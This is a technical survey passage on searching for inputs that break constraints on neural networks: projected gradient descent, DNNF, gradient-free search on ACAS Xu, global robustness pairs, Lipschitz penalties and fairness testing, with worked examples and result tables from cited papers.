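Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, offers another choice of formulas. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes using it to attack rules such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". The method attaches small linear classifiers to a network's hidden layers to detect "red" and "octagonal", and searches near a given image for a change that breaks the rule. The choice of formula affects whether the search can start. Suppose the rule is "if a then b", with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. Its degree of failure is the "and" of a and 1 − b. The product version gives 0.12, with slopes of 0.4 in a and −0.3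 in b. The minimum gives 0.3 and a slope only in a. The Łukasiewicz version, max(0, a − b), gives zero and no slope in either. Fischer and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, for flat stretches of this kind. Dankworth and Schwalbe's paper is a proposal, and its claim that such attacks will make retraining more efficient is a hypothesis.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

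Once there is a loss or margin to reduce, projected gradient descent works as follows:

1. Choose a starting input in the domain, either from the data or at random.
2. Run the network forward to compute the margin and backward to compute its gradient with respect to the input.
3. Move the input against the gradient by a chosen step size.
4. If the new input lies outside the domain, replace it with the nearest permitted one. In a box, this means setting each value that is too high or too low to its limit.
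5. Check the original constraint at the new input, and stop if it fails.
6. Otherwise repeat from step 2. After a set number of steps, restart from another input, until the time runs out.

There are three common ways to take step 3. A plain step multiplies the gradient by the step size, so the search moves slowly where the slope is gentle and may overshoot where it is steep. A normalised step has a fixed length in the direction of the gradient. A sign step changes every input by the same amount, using only the sign of each derivative. As the dual norm implies, this is the steepest direction when distance is measured as the largest change in any single input, but it changes an input with a derivative of 0.001 as much as one with a derivative of 100.

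Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, give an example that is small enough to calculate by hand. A ReLU network has inputs x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, and its output must stay below 15. The four outputs they list all equal x₁ + 2x₂, so this calculation uses that formula. The margin is 15 minus the output, and its gradient is (−1, −2). Sign steps of size 1 from (4, 2) give:

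| Step | Input after moving | Input after projection | Output | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (4, 2) | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | (7, 5) | (6, 5) | 16 | −1 |

The third step leaves the box, and projection moves the point back to the corner (6, 5), where the output breaks the limit. The output at (7, 5) is even higher, but that input is outside the domain, so it doesn't count as a violation. Normalised steps of length 1 reach an output of only 14.7 after three steps and break the limit on the fourth, while plain gradient steps with a step size of 1 break it on the second.

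This network has a single slope, so every start succeeds. In most networks, a search can end at a local minimum where the margin is still positive, so step 6 restarts it. If the search reaches a violation from 10% of the domain, at least one of 29 random starts succeeds with a probability of about 95%. But nobody knows this share in advance, and if it is 1%, all 29 starts fail about 75% of the time.

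The final check must use the original constraint, network and units, because the loss may contain approximations and rescaled inputs. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) applies the same rule to 13 verifiers. It runs the network on each counterexample that a verifier returns, to check that the violation is real.

Other gradient methods can replace PGD. Fischer and colleagues used PGD for training, but for single queries they chose L-BFGS-B, a slower and more sophisticated method that also keeps inputs inside a box. They tested 18 types of query on five image datasets, with ten queries per type and dataset and a limit of two minutes each. For one type, they searched a 100-dimensional box for an input that would make an image generator produce an image that two classifiers put in different classes. The searches usually succeeded, mostly within 40 seconds. For the queries that failed, nobody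 knows whether a solution exists.

### General constraints as robustness problems

Many programs search for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a classifier's answer. These programs could not be used directly on a rule like DroNet's, because they could only look for changes of class. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues made them usable for such rules with a tool called DNNF, which builds a new classifier around the original network.

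DNNF first negates the constraint and rewrites the negation as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a set of linear inequalities, and an input that satisfies all of them violates the constraint. The DroNet rule gives two alternatives, a sharp turn to one side or to the other when the probability of collision is low, and DNNF turns each one into a separate problem.

It then adds a layer in front of the network that maps inputs between 0 and 1 to their original ranges. The new classifier's domain is the unit cube, which is the set of all points within 0.5 of its centre when distance is measured as the largest change in any single input. An attack designed to search the neighbourhood of one input can therefore search the whole domain.

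Finally, DNNF adds two layers to the end of the network. Each inequality has a ReLU unit that is zero when the inequality holds and positive when it doesn't. The sum of these units is the score for class 0, "no violation", and the score for class 1 is always zero. When every inequality holds, the sum is zero and the input is a counterexample.

For an alternative like this, the sum is essentially the loss DL2 would produce. The two systems differ in how they treat "or". At p = 0.3 and s = 0, DL2's steering term is flat, whereas DNNF's two problems have slopes of −1 and +1 in the steering angle. However, DNNF needs one search per alternative, and a long constraint can have many alternatives. The scales of the terms remain a problem in both systems.

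The method fully covered 16 of 17 sets of test problems from the verification literature. The exception involved a property of a cruise control system over time. However, the software accepted only boxes as input domains, which was enough for 13 of the sets.

Shriver and colleagues compared five gradient attacks, including PGD, with random fuzzing and with verifiers of the time, allowing one hour per problem. They used 100 problems about self-driving networks with 30,000 inputs, and each problem covered only part of the domain. The verifiers found 33 violations. The attacks found 82, including all 33. PGD found 73 of the 82, and the fuzzer found none.

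Results on the whole-domain constraints were more mixed. For two networks that classify handwritten digits, PGD broke all 20 constraints of the form "the scores for classes a and b are closer to each other than either is to the score for c", but so did the fuzzer, which suggests that violations were easy to find. On DroNet, PGD and a similar attack with a fixed start broke all ten constraints, while the verifiers couldn't process the network's structure. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, from the study by Katz and colleagues, have only five inputs, and on these random fuzzing found more violations than any of the gradient attacks.

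PGD had an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters restarted it from new random inputs until it succeeded or time ran out. They ran each of the other gradient attacks only once, since those always return the same result. They suspect that much of PGD's success came from the restarts.

### Search without gradients on ACAS Xu

Das and Mohalik searched without gradients, using only the network's outputs. They argue that a ReLU network's gradient takes a lot of computation and doesn't exist everywhere. This objection is weak because one backward pass computes the gradient, and the inputs where it doesn't exist have zero volume. Their results still show how far a search can get without gradients.

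Their program draws a batch of random inputs from the domain and runs the network on each. If none breaks the constraint, it randomly picks one input variable and one of the inputs that came closest to breaking it. It then narrows that variable's range to cut off the worse inputs, and draws the next batch from the smaller box. In the small example with the limit of 15, the inputs (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4) give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. The program narrows x₁ towards 6, and a later draw of (6, 5) breaks the limit.

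A cut can also remove the violation. Suppose the batch contains (4, 4.9), with an output of 13.8, and (6, 4) is still the best input. If the program chooses x₂, it moves the upper limit of x₂ to a random value between 4 and 4.9. A violation requires x₂ to be at least 4.5, so more than half of the possible cuts eliminate every violation. After such a cut, the program has to start again with new random numbers.

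Das and Mohalik tested 45 ACAS Xu networks against 10 safety properties, with 150 inputs per batch and a limit of 60 seconds. Testing all 450 combinations took 4.5 hours on an ordinary computer. Their search found a violation in every combination where the verifier nnenum reported one. They then ran the search 100 times on each combination with a violation and published times for the 43 on which it succeeded in more than 90 runs.

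| Property and network | Inputs tried | Time without gradients | nnenum | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, network 4_7 | 44 | 0.008 s | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| 2, network 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 s | 50 s | 6 s |
| 2, network 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 s | 1 s | 17 s |
| 2, network 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 s | 29 s | 33 s |
| 3, network 1_7 | 1 | 0.007 s | 0.7 s | 0.05 s |
| 8, network 2_9 | 22,643 | 5 s | 0.1 s | 6 s |

In 38 of the 43 combinations, the search took less than a second, largely because the problems were easy. For properties 3 and 4, the first random input broke the constraint on all three violated networks. In 25 of the 43 combinations, the search needed no more than 150 inputs, the size of the first batch, which the program draws before it has any results to learn from. The easy problems also help explain why fuzzing did so well on the same networks in the DNNF experiments.

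The published times omit eight violated combinations for which the search found violations less reliably. One involves property 7, which covers by far the largest part of the input domain of the ten properties. The search may also have been less reliable there because it raises or lowers the score of a single output, while the constraint concerns how that score compares with others. It can therefore move the score in the intended direction without getting closer to a violation.

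Das and Mohalik did not run a gradient attack, so their times don't show whether PGD would have been faster. A few thousand random draws cover a five-input domain fairly well, but the fuzzer found no violating input for the self-driving networks, which have 30,000 inputs.

### Networks that stand in for physical systems

Kundu and colleagues used DNNF in 2025 to look for faults in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. Their examples include an automatic transmission, an aircraft's ground collision avoidance system and a row of cars with adaptive cruise control. Engineers usually have only a simulator of such a system, so they can't compute its input gradient. The researchers therefore simulated many random runs and trained a ReLU network to predict the system's state from its initial state, the control signal and the time. They then used PGD and other attacks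 to search this surrogate for unsafe states.

A counterexample for the surrogate may be harmless in the system that the surrogate imitates, so the simulator ran the candidate after each search. If the system stayed safe, the program excluded that candidate and searched again. On one oscillator problem, PGD needed up to five such repetitions.

The surrogate networks led to real counterexamples in 14 of 37 problems. A rival method in the same paper, which trained a decision tree on simulated runs and drew new runs from the region the tree marked as dangerous, found them in 33. The gap is partly because 13 of the 37 problems involve conditions over time that the network method can't express. On the other 24, the networks solved 14 and the trees 23. The one problem that only the networks solved was a speed limit in the automatic transmission, where PGD succeeded in one run out of ten.

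PGD was the fastest of the four attacks. The verifier nnenum was often faster than PGD, taking about 4 seconds on one problem with two water tanks where PGD took almost 1,000, but it timed out on two navigation problems that PGD solved. These times exclude training the surrogate, which took up to 4.3 hours, whereas the times for decision trees include training. Even an accurate gradient may lead the search to the wrong place if the surrogate is inaccurate, and the experiment does not distinguish errors in the surrogate from failures of the search.

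### The worst violation of a physical limit

For a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid, the size of a violation matters as much as whether one exists. A line that carries slightly more than its rated power may keep working for a while, but a large overload can damage it. The search should therefore use a signed margin and continue after the first violation.

Suppose a network predicts the flow on a line as 0.6d₁ + 0.5d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the demands of two towns, each between 0 and 100 megawatts. The line is rated at 100 megawatts. A search with sign steps of 5 from (50, 50) reaches (95, 95) after nine steps, where the predicted flow is 104.5 megawatts. DL2's loss is zero there, so the search ends with an overload of 4.5 megawatts. A search that uses the signed margin takes one more step to (100, 100), where the overload reaches its maximum of 10 megawatts.

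In a real network, the largest overload that a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst one. An upper bound requires a verifier. A grid also has many lines, and the gradient of the smallest margin over all of them comes from only one line at a time. Running a separate search for each line avoids this but takes more computation.

Power balance requires generation to equal demand plus losses. This equality needs a tolerance before a falsifier can use it, for the same reason as the fairness constraint. A violation may also exist only in the network's prediction. To find out whether the grid itself would be overloaded, engineers have to repeat the calculation with a conventional solver, as Kundu and colleagues did with their simulators.

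### Whole numbers and categories

If an input must be a whole number, the simplest approach is to ignore this during the search, round the result and check the constraint again. The rounded input may no longer violate the constraint, because the violating region may lie entirely between two whole numbers.

Adding the restriction to the loss can push an input toward the wrong permitted value. For an input v that must be 0 or 1, DL2's rules give the loss term |v| · |v − 1|. Between 0 and 1 this equals v(1 − v), which is flat at 0.5 and slopes down on either side toward the nearer permitted value. An input that starts at 0.2 therefore tends to move to 0, even if the violation requires a 1.

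Networks usually receive a category such as occupation as a row of zeros with a single 1. The gradient then gives a rough estimate of how switching categories would change the output. If the derivatives for three occupations are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, switching from the first to the second should raise the output by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But a switch is a large jump, and hidden units can turn on or off along the way. For example, the unit ReLU(c₂ − 0.5), where c₂ is 1 for the second occupation and 0 otherwise, is inactive for a person in the first occupation. Its gradient there is zero, so the estimated change is zero, but switching to the second occupation raises the unit's value by 0.5.

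With only a few categories, a falsifier can run a separate gradient search over the remaining inputs for every combination. Three features with 2, 5 and 8 categories require 80 searches. Ten features with 5 categories each would require almost 10 million, so the falsifier has to try changing one category at a time instead, perhaps ranking the changes by their gradient estimates. Text consists entirely of categorical choices. Fischer and colleagues mention that an earlier system by Minervini and Riedel used a discrete search to look for sentences on which a language network breaks logical rules. Random sampling avoids the difficulty because it can be restricted to permitted values.

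### The largest whole-domain searches

DroNet has more than 475,000 neurons and takes 40,000 pixels as input, the largest input domain for a global constraint in these experiments. Shriver and colleagues also searched for inputs on which two image classifiers disagree. The two networks together have more than 650,000 neurons and take the same 3,072 numbers as input. Of the 291 constraints in that set, 91 covered the whole domain and the other 200 covered regions around given images. PGD found the most violations, but fuzzing and two other attacks each found at least one that no other method found.

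Fischer and colleagues ran queries on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. However, several of their example queries keep the input close to a given image or fix part of it, so the network's size does not indicate how much of the domain a search covered.

A whole domain of images is mostly noise. DroNet's domain includes every possible combination of 40,000 grey values, and a drone's camera will never produce most of these images. A counterexample proves that the network breaks the constraint as written, even if the image looks like static. Whether the same fault would ever make the drone turn sharply in flight depends on how close the image is to something the camera could see, which the constraint does not take into account.

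## Experiments that search for violating pairs of inputs

A violation of global robustness is a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs differ too much. A falsifier therefore has to choose both inputs and keep them close together, while being able to move the pair anywhere in the domain.

### Two copies of one network

Computer scientists call a requirement that compares several runs of the same system a hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue build the larger network from two copies of the original, and its output is the violation margin. Its first part takes a list of free numbers and generates a pair of inputs, one for each copy.

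For global robustness on a box with n inputs, the free numbers are the n values of x and n shifts τ. If distance is the largest change in any single input, each shift lies between −ε and ε. The first part returns x and x + τ, with x + τ clipped to the box. Clipping requires only minima and maxima, which ReLU units can compute exactly because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The search space is a box with 2n dimensions, and every point in it gives a permitted pair, so PGD can search it without a loss term for the distance between the inputs.

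Some constraints on pairs require searching over fewer numbers. Monotonicity needs n + 1 if both copies of the network share all the other inputs, because only the monotonic feature has two values. For individual fairness, the first part fills in every possible value of the sensitive attribute, so an attribute with five categories requires five copies of the network but no extra numbers to search.

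Boetius and Leue did not test their encoding experimentally, but the small network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how a gradient search behaves in this space. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.15, and the search starts from x = (0.5, 0.2) and τ = (0.02, 0). The outputs are 1.00 and 1.04, so the margin is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. The derivative of the margin with respect to τ₁ is −2. Three steps of 0.02 in τ₁ increase the difference between the outputs to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The last difference exceeds δ and so breaks the constraint.

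The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both zero. Within a linear region, moving the two inputs together changes both outputs by the same amount, so the gradient shows how to change the difference between the inputs but not where to move the pair. If the region is too flat to contain a violation, the search has to restart somewhere else.

### Alternating steps on two images

Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, searched for two nearly identical images that a classifier puts in different classes. Their main method, global PGD, changes one image at a time:

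1. Take a starting image and create its partner by adding random noise of at most ε to each pixel.
2. Hold the second image fixed and add random noise to the first. Then take 30 sign steps of size ε/10 that move the first image away from the class the network gives to the second. After each step, clip every pixel to within ε of the same pixel in the second image.
3. Hold the first image fixed and do the same to the second.
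4. Record the pair and return to step 2, for 100 rounds in total.

The published algorithm clips each image only to the box around its partner. On a bounded domain, a falsifier also has to clip each image to the permitted pixel range.

This method can move a pair across the domain. Suppose a classifier with one input returns class 1 at 0.5 or above and class 0 below 0.5. Both inputs start at 0.72, ε is 0.1, and there is no random noise. Both inputs have class 1, so they take turns moving away from class 1. The first input moves to 0.62, the second to 0.52, and the first to 0.42, where its class changes to 0. The second input now moves away from class 0, which keeps it at 0.52. The inputs 0.42 and 0.52 are a violating pair. An ordinary robustness search around 0.72 with the same ε would have gone no lower than 0.62.

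A pixel can change by at most 2ε in each round, so it can change by up to 200ε over 100 rounds. Hu and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 for handwritten digits, which allows a change of up to 20 times the full pixel range. They used an ε of 0.005 for colour photographs, which allows a change of up to one full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### A sampler guided by extreme-value theory

Alternating gradient steps can end at a local maximum of the loss. To escape from such points, Hu and colleagues added a random search that aims for unusually high losses. It relies on a theorem about the largest value in a large sample. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, the shape belongs to one family:

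F(l) = exp(−(1 + ξ(l − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

F(l) is the probability that the largest loss is at most l. μ, σ and ξ set the location, spread and shape of the distribution. When ξ is zero, the formula is replaced by its limit as ξ approaches zero.

The search begins with 10 rounds of global PGD for the digits and 30 for the photographs, to collect high losses. In each later round, it draws 59 candidate pairs near the current pair and keeps the one with the highest loss. The 59 draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of possible candidates. The search then fits the distribution to the highest losses found so far and decides at random whether to replace the current pair with the new candidate.

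The program uses the gradient of the loss to guide how it draws each new pair. It first chooses a midpoint from a bell-shaped distribution that is wider along the gradient than in other directions. For the digits, the standard deviation is 1.2ε along the gradient and 0.3ε across it. The program then places the two images on opposite sides of the midpoint, ε/2 away in every pixel. The direction in each pixel follows the sign of the gradient with probability 95%, or 99% for the photographs.

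The probability of accepting a candidate depends on

p(new loss)·q(back) / [p(current loss)·q(forward)],

where p is the density of the fitted distribution, q(forward) is the density with which the program draws the new pair from the current one, and q(back) is the density for the reverse move. If the ratio is at least 1, the program always accepts the candidate. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. The density p is highest at a typical record loss and falls beyond it. The program can therefore reject an exceptionally bad violation in favour of a more typical one, so a falsifier that wants the worst pair should store every candidate.

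### Results on digits and photographs

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added an eleventh class, "meaningless", and trained the networks to assign images of random noise to it. Their digit classifier had four trained layers and reached 99.43% accuracy. For the photographs they used VGG16, an older standard network, which reached 94.25%.

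They also hardened a copy of each network with adversarial training, which adds images altered by an ordinary PGD attack to the training data. Each global search started from 100 images and recorded one pair per round, for a total of 10,000 pairs. The table compares the share of pairs whose two images have different classes to the success rate of an ordinary PGD attack around fixed images.

| Network | Starting images | Ordinary PGD | Global PGD | Sampler |
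|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test images | 29.59% | 99.94% | 99.93% |
| MNIST | Noise | 49.44% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| MNIST, hardened | Test images | 3.88% | 99.50% | 99.38% |
| MNIST, hardened | Noise | 0.00% | 99.58% | 99.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | 43.92% | 99.71% | 99.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.00% | 98.33% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | Test images | 21.19% | 98.26% | 98.25% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | Noise | 0.00% | 95.88% | 95.89% |

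Each of the 100 starts contributes 100 successive pairs, and a pair that has reached a boundary between classes tends to stay there, so the 10,000 pairs are not independent discoveries. For the ordinary MNIST network, global PGD failed on only six pairs from test images, so at least 94 of the 100 starts must have succeeded in the first round.

The sampler usually found more severe violations. Hu and colleagues ran both methods from the same 100 starts in each of eight settings and compared the final pairs. In seven settings, the sampler's pair had the higher loss for most starts, including 97 of the 100 starts from test images on the ordinary MNIST network. The exception was the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with test images, where the sampler's pair had the higher loss for only 12 starts.

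Hu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training gives little or no defence against global attacks. The success rates support this, but the effect on the loss was mixed. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the average loss under global PGD from 11.30 to 4.77 for test images and from 6.70 to 3.03 for noise. On MNIST, it reduced the average loss from 10.18 to 8.61 for test images but raised it from 6.58 to 12.07 for noise. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a loss of 11.30 means that the network gives one image's class a probability of about 0.00001 on the other image in the pair. At a loss of 4.77, this probability is nearly 0.01, so the adversarially trained network changes its answer less sharply.

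Some of the pairs were recognisable images. One search started from noise and ended with two images that both resemble an 8, but the network put them in different classes. Other pairs still looked like noise.

### The decision boundary and the right to abstain

Hu and colleagues tested a strict global version of robustness. On a box, only a classifier that gives every input the same class can satisfy it, because small steps connect any two inputs. This explains the success rates close to 100% more simply than a weakness in these networks would. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that the usual definitions of robustness, including this one, are flawed.

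A falsifier can find a step that changes the class without using gradients. It takes two images that the network puts in different classes and runs the network on the image halfway between them. The class there must differ from the class of at least one of the two images, so the falsifier can repeat the process on that half of the path, halving the distance each time. If no pixel differs by more than 1 at the start, eight halvings bring the images within 0.004 of each other. Ten runs of the network, including two on the original images, are therefore enough to find a violating pair at the ε of 0.005 that Hu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. A perfect classifier would fail this test too, so the success rates don't measure how good a network is. The losses and pairs such as the two 8s are more informative.

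Izza and Marques-Silva use an example with one input variable and five training points. The points at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 are in class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1 are in class 1. A standard program learned a classifier that changes class at about 0.695 and gets all five points right. But for any ε, two inputs within ε of each other on either side of 0.695 receive different classes, and moving the boundary would only move the violation to the new boundary.

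The strict constraint can hold if the domain has a suitable gap. If the inputs in this example had to be below 0.4 or above 0.7, a classifier with its boundary in the gap would satisfy the constraint for an ε of 0.1. A box has no such gap, so the constraint has to change. Izza and Marques-Silva object to limiting the change in the scores instead, because a small change in the scores can still change the class.

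The other option is to let the classifier abstain near the boundary, using the "no prediction" output of Leino and colleagues. Boetius and Leue express this as a hyperproperty. Two inputs within ε of each other satisfy it if the classifier abstains on at least one of them or gives both the same class. Their margin for a pair is the largest of three numbers: the lead of the "no prediction" score at each of the two inputs, and a number that is negative when the inputs have no winning class in common.

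In the example with five points, suppose that ε is 0.1 and the classifier abstains from 0.645 to 0.745, a strip centred on its boundary. No permitted pair has inputs on both sides of the strip, so the constraint holds. However, the classifier no longer answers for the training point at 0.7. A classifier with its boundary at 0.55 could abstain from 0.5 to 0.6 and still answer for all five points. The revised constraint can therefore distinguish between classifiers that both fail the strict one. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the revised constraint, so a test result means little unless we also know the share of real inputs that the classifier answers.

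Slopes matter more for the constraint of Athavale and colleagues, which covers only confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes and both predictions must have a probability of at least 90%. In a violating pair, the lead of one class over the other, measured in logits, must change from at least 2.2 to at most −2.2 within a distance of ε. With an ε of 0.1, the average slope between the two inputs is at least 44. A falsifier for this constraint therefore has to find a steep part of the network, whereas the strict constraint fails at any decision boundary, however small the slope.

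### Pairs that break a Lipschitz bound

For a Lipschitz bound, the falsifier looks for a pair of inputs with a high ratio of output change to input distance. Researchers first needed such pairs for training. In a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another, the critic, scores them. The critic must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Penalising the critic for pairs of images that exceed this bound can encourage it to comply, but an earlier attempt with randomly drawn pairs had worked only on toy datasets.

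Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, hypothesizes that random pairs are usually far from the largest violation. Geometry supports this for pairs made by adding random noise. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient typically has a size of about 1/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a small random step typically captures only about 1/55 of the slope. If a critic has a slope of 10, ten times the permitted value, the ratio would typically be about 0.18. The probability that a random direction gives a ratio above the permitted value of 1 is about 3 in 100 million. Two images drawn from the data, by contrast, are usually far apart, so the ratio averages the slopes along a long path and can hide a short steep section.

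Terjék therefore searches for the partner of each image. The penalty for an image x is

max(|f(x) − f(x + r)| / ‖r‖ − K, 0),

where r is the shift that makes the ratio as large as possible and K is the permitted Lipschitz constant. Finding the best r exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so he approximates it with power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction of length 1.
2. Shift the image a very small distance in this direction and compute the gradient, with respect to the shift, of the distance between the two outputs.
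3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new direction. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary.
4. Multiply the direction by a randomly drawn length to obtain r.

The shift in step 2 can't be zero, because at zero the distance between the outputs is at its minimum and has no useful gradient. For a critic with one output, one iteration gives the direction of the input gradient or its opposite, apart from the effect of the small shift. A network with several outputs may need more iterations. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, where the first output changes by 3 per unit of the first input and the second changes by 1 per unit of the second. The random direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a ratio of 1.97, which satisfies a bound of 2. One iteration changes the direction to about (0.99, 0.15), which gives a ratio of 2.97, close to the maximum of 3.

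This procedure looks for the steepest direction at a given image. It doesn't search the domain for the steepest point, and because the images come from the data or the generator, violations elsewhere receive no penalty. The approximation also chooses the direction using a very small shift and then uses it for a longer one, over which the slope may have changed. Terjék says the approximation is crude and takes little computation, since it requires one backward pass per iteration. He reports that critics trained with it led to image generators that were competitive with the best of the time, but that result concerns image quality and doesn't show that the critics satisfied the bound.

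For tuning, Terjék recommends counting how many images in each batch have a partner that breaks the bound. If the count is close to zero, the penalty may be stronger than necessary, or the search may be missing violations.

### How often random neighbours break a bound

Random pairs are still attractive because they need no gradient search. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) use them in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* to train a network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. A classifier compares this embedding with those of a few prototype images. If the classifier's answer does not change within a distance m of the embedding, and the network never stretches distances by more than a factor of L, then the answer does not change within m/L of the image.

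Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032. For each training image, they created one neighbour by adding random noise, and they added a penalty if the distance between the network's outputs for the two images was more than L times the distance between the images themselves. At the end of training, they measured how many such pairs still broke this bound. The third dataset, Imagenette, contains photographs from ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

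| Dataset | Weight of penalty | Pairs that break the bound | Average stretch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
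| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

Khan and colleagues chose a weight of 10 for their main experiments. At this weight, a quarter of the MNIST pairs broke the bound, even though the average stretch was below it. These percentages cover only pairs of a training image and a random neighbour, which the penalty targets, so they do not measure how much of the whole domain violates the bound. A gradient search could find much larger violations near the same images.

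A rough calculation indicates how far the largest stretch exceeds the average. The CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 numbers to 64. For any linear function with these input and output sizes, the largest stretch is at least √(3072/64), or about 6.9, times the root-mean-square stretch over random directions. If the network were linear over the distance of the noise, the average stretch of 0.081 would imply that some pair has a stretch of at least 0.56, more than 17 times the target.

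The same calculation casts doubt on their conclusion that ordinary training already keeps the stretch below 0.707. They inferred this because the penalty had almost no effect when they set L to 0.707 or higher. But with a weight of 1, the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.200, which by the same estimate implies a maximum of at least 1.4. The penalty can have little effect even when the steepest pair breaks the bound, because random neighbours may all satisfy it.

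Training with the penalty could still improve robustness. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, while all the networks without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, prototype classifiers with and without the penalty showed no difference in robustness under a different attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. Khan and colleagues describe all their robustness results as empirical because the formula m/L is a guarantee only if the bound holds.

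They also report that in early tests they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack tried to raise, which other experimenters could easily do too. The penalty weakened the attack and made the network appear much more robust than it was. A falsifier's loss should measure only the constraint under test, even if the network was trained with additional terms.

### Search for steep pairs without derivatives

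Concolic testing, a technique from software engineering, alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and analysing it symbolically to find new ones. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt it to neural networks and use it to test several properties, including Lipschitz bounds. They divide the domain into overlapping boxes so that any two inputs within a chosen distance share a box. They then search each box for two inputs whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs, where c is the proposed Lipschitz constant.

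They call the share of boxes with such a pair Lipschitz coverage. High coverage here means that the network breaks the bound in many places, whereas in ordinary software testing it means that the tests have exercised much of the program. At 60% coverage, 60% of the boxes contain a known violation, and the rest may contain undiscovered violations or none. Coverage therefore gives only a rough picture of where the network is too steep.

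Within each box, the program starts with a representative input t₀ and searches for an input t₁ within a distance Δ of t₀ whose output differs as much as possible from the output at t₀. It stops with a violation if the ratio exceeds c at any point. If the first search finds no violation, the program holds t₁ fixed and moves the other input, starting from t₀, to increase the difference further. It can then continue by switching which input is fixed, much like the alternating steps of Hu and colleagues.

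Sun and colleagues use compass search for both stages. In its basic form, this method tries a step up and a step down in each input, moves if the result improves, and shortens the step if nothing helps. It needs no derivatives, so it works even when the network's gradient is unavailable or zero at the starting point, provided a step is large enough to change the output. But checking every direction for an MNIST image takes 1,568 runs of the network, while one backward pass gives all 784 derivatives. Compass search is guaranteed to approach a point where small steps no longer help, but this may be only a local maximum.

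The search maximises the change in output rather than the ratio. In the first stage, no input is more than Δ from t₀, so the change divided by Δ is a lower bound on the ratio. But the search can miss a steep rise over a short distance if a gentle rise over a longer distance changes the output more. Suppose c is 4 and Δ is 0.1. To the left of t₀, the output rises with a slope of 1 for the full distance. To the right, it rises with a slope of 5 for only 0.01 and then stays flat. The largest change is 0.1, on the left, but the violation is on the right, where the ratio reaches 5 and the change is only 0.05. The program checks the ratio as it searches, so it can still find the violation, but only if it happens to test a short enough step to the right.

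### Pairs that differ in a sensitive attribute

To test individual fairness, a falsifier can run the network for every value of the sensitive attribute and use gradients to choose the remaining features. Two fairness-testing programs, ADF (2020) and EIDIG (2021), do this in two stages. The first stage starts from people spread across the data and moves them towards the decision boundary, where a change in the sensitive attribute is most likely to change the outcome. It changes one of the other features only when the gradients for both versions of the person point the same way on that feature. The second stage looks for more violations near each one the first stage found. It mostly changes features with small gradients, since these changes are least likely to remove the violation. Unlike ADF, EIDIG uses momentum in the first stage, and it computes gradients less often in the second.

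A simple loan model shows what each stage contributes. Suppose the model approves an application if

x − 0.5 + 0.04s + 0.01w ≥ 0,

where s is a sensitive attribute with the values 0 and 1, and x and w are other features between 0 and 1. With w = 0, the decision depends on s only if x is at least 0.46 and less than 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.60 is approved in either case. Four steps of 0.03 against the gradient lead to x = 0.48, where the model approves the applicant if s is 1 and rejects the same applicant if s is 0.

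The second stage can then vary w, which changes the score by at most 0.01, so the violation remains at every value of w. A hundred different values would give a hundred more violating pairs, all with the same cause. The number of pairs a program finds is therefore a poor measure of how much of the domain is unfair, because it depends on how many nearby variations the second stage tries. A random search over the whole domain doesn't produce such clusters, so a comparison of the two searches should also count the separate parts of the domain that contain a violation.

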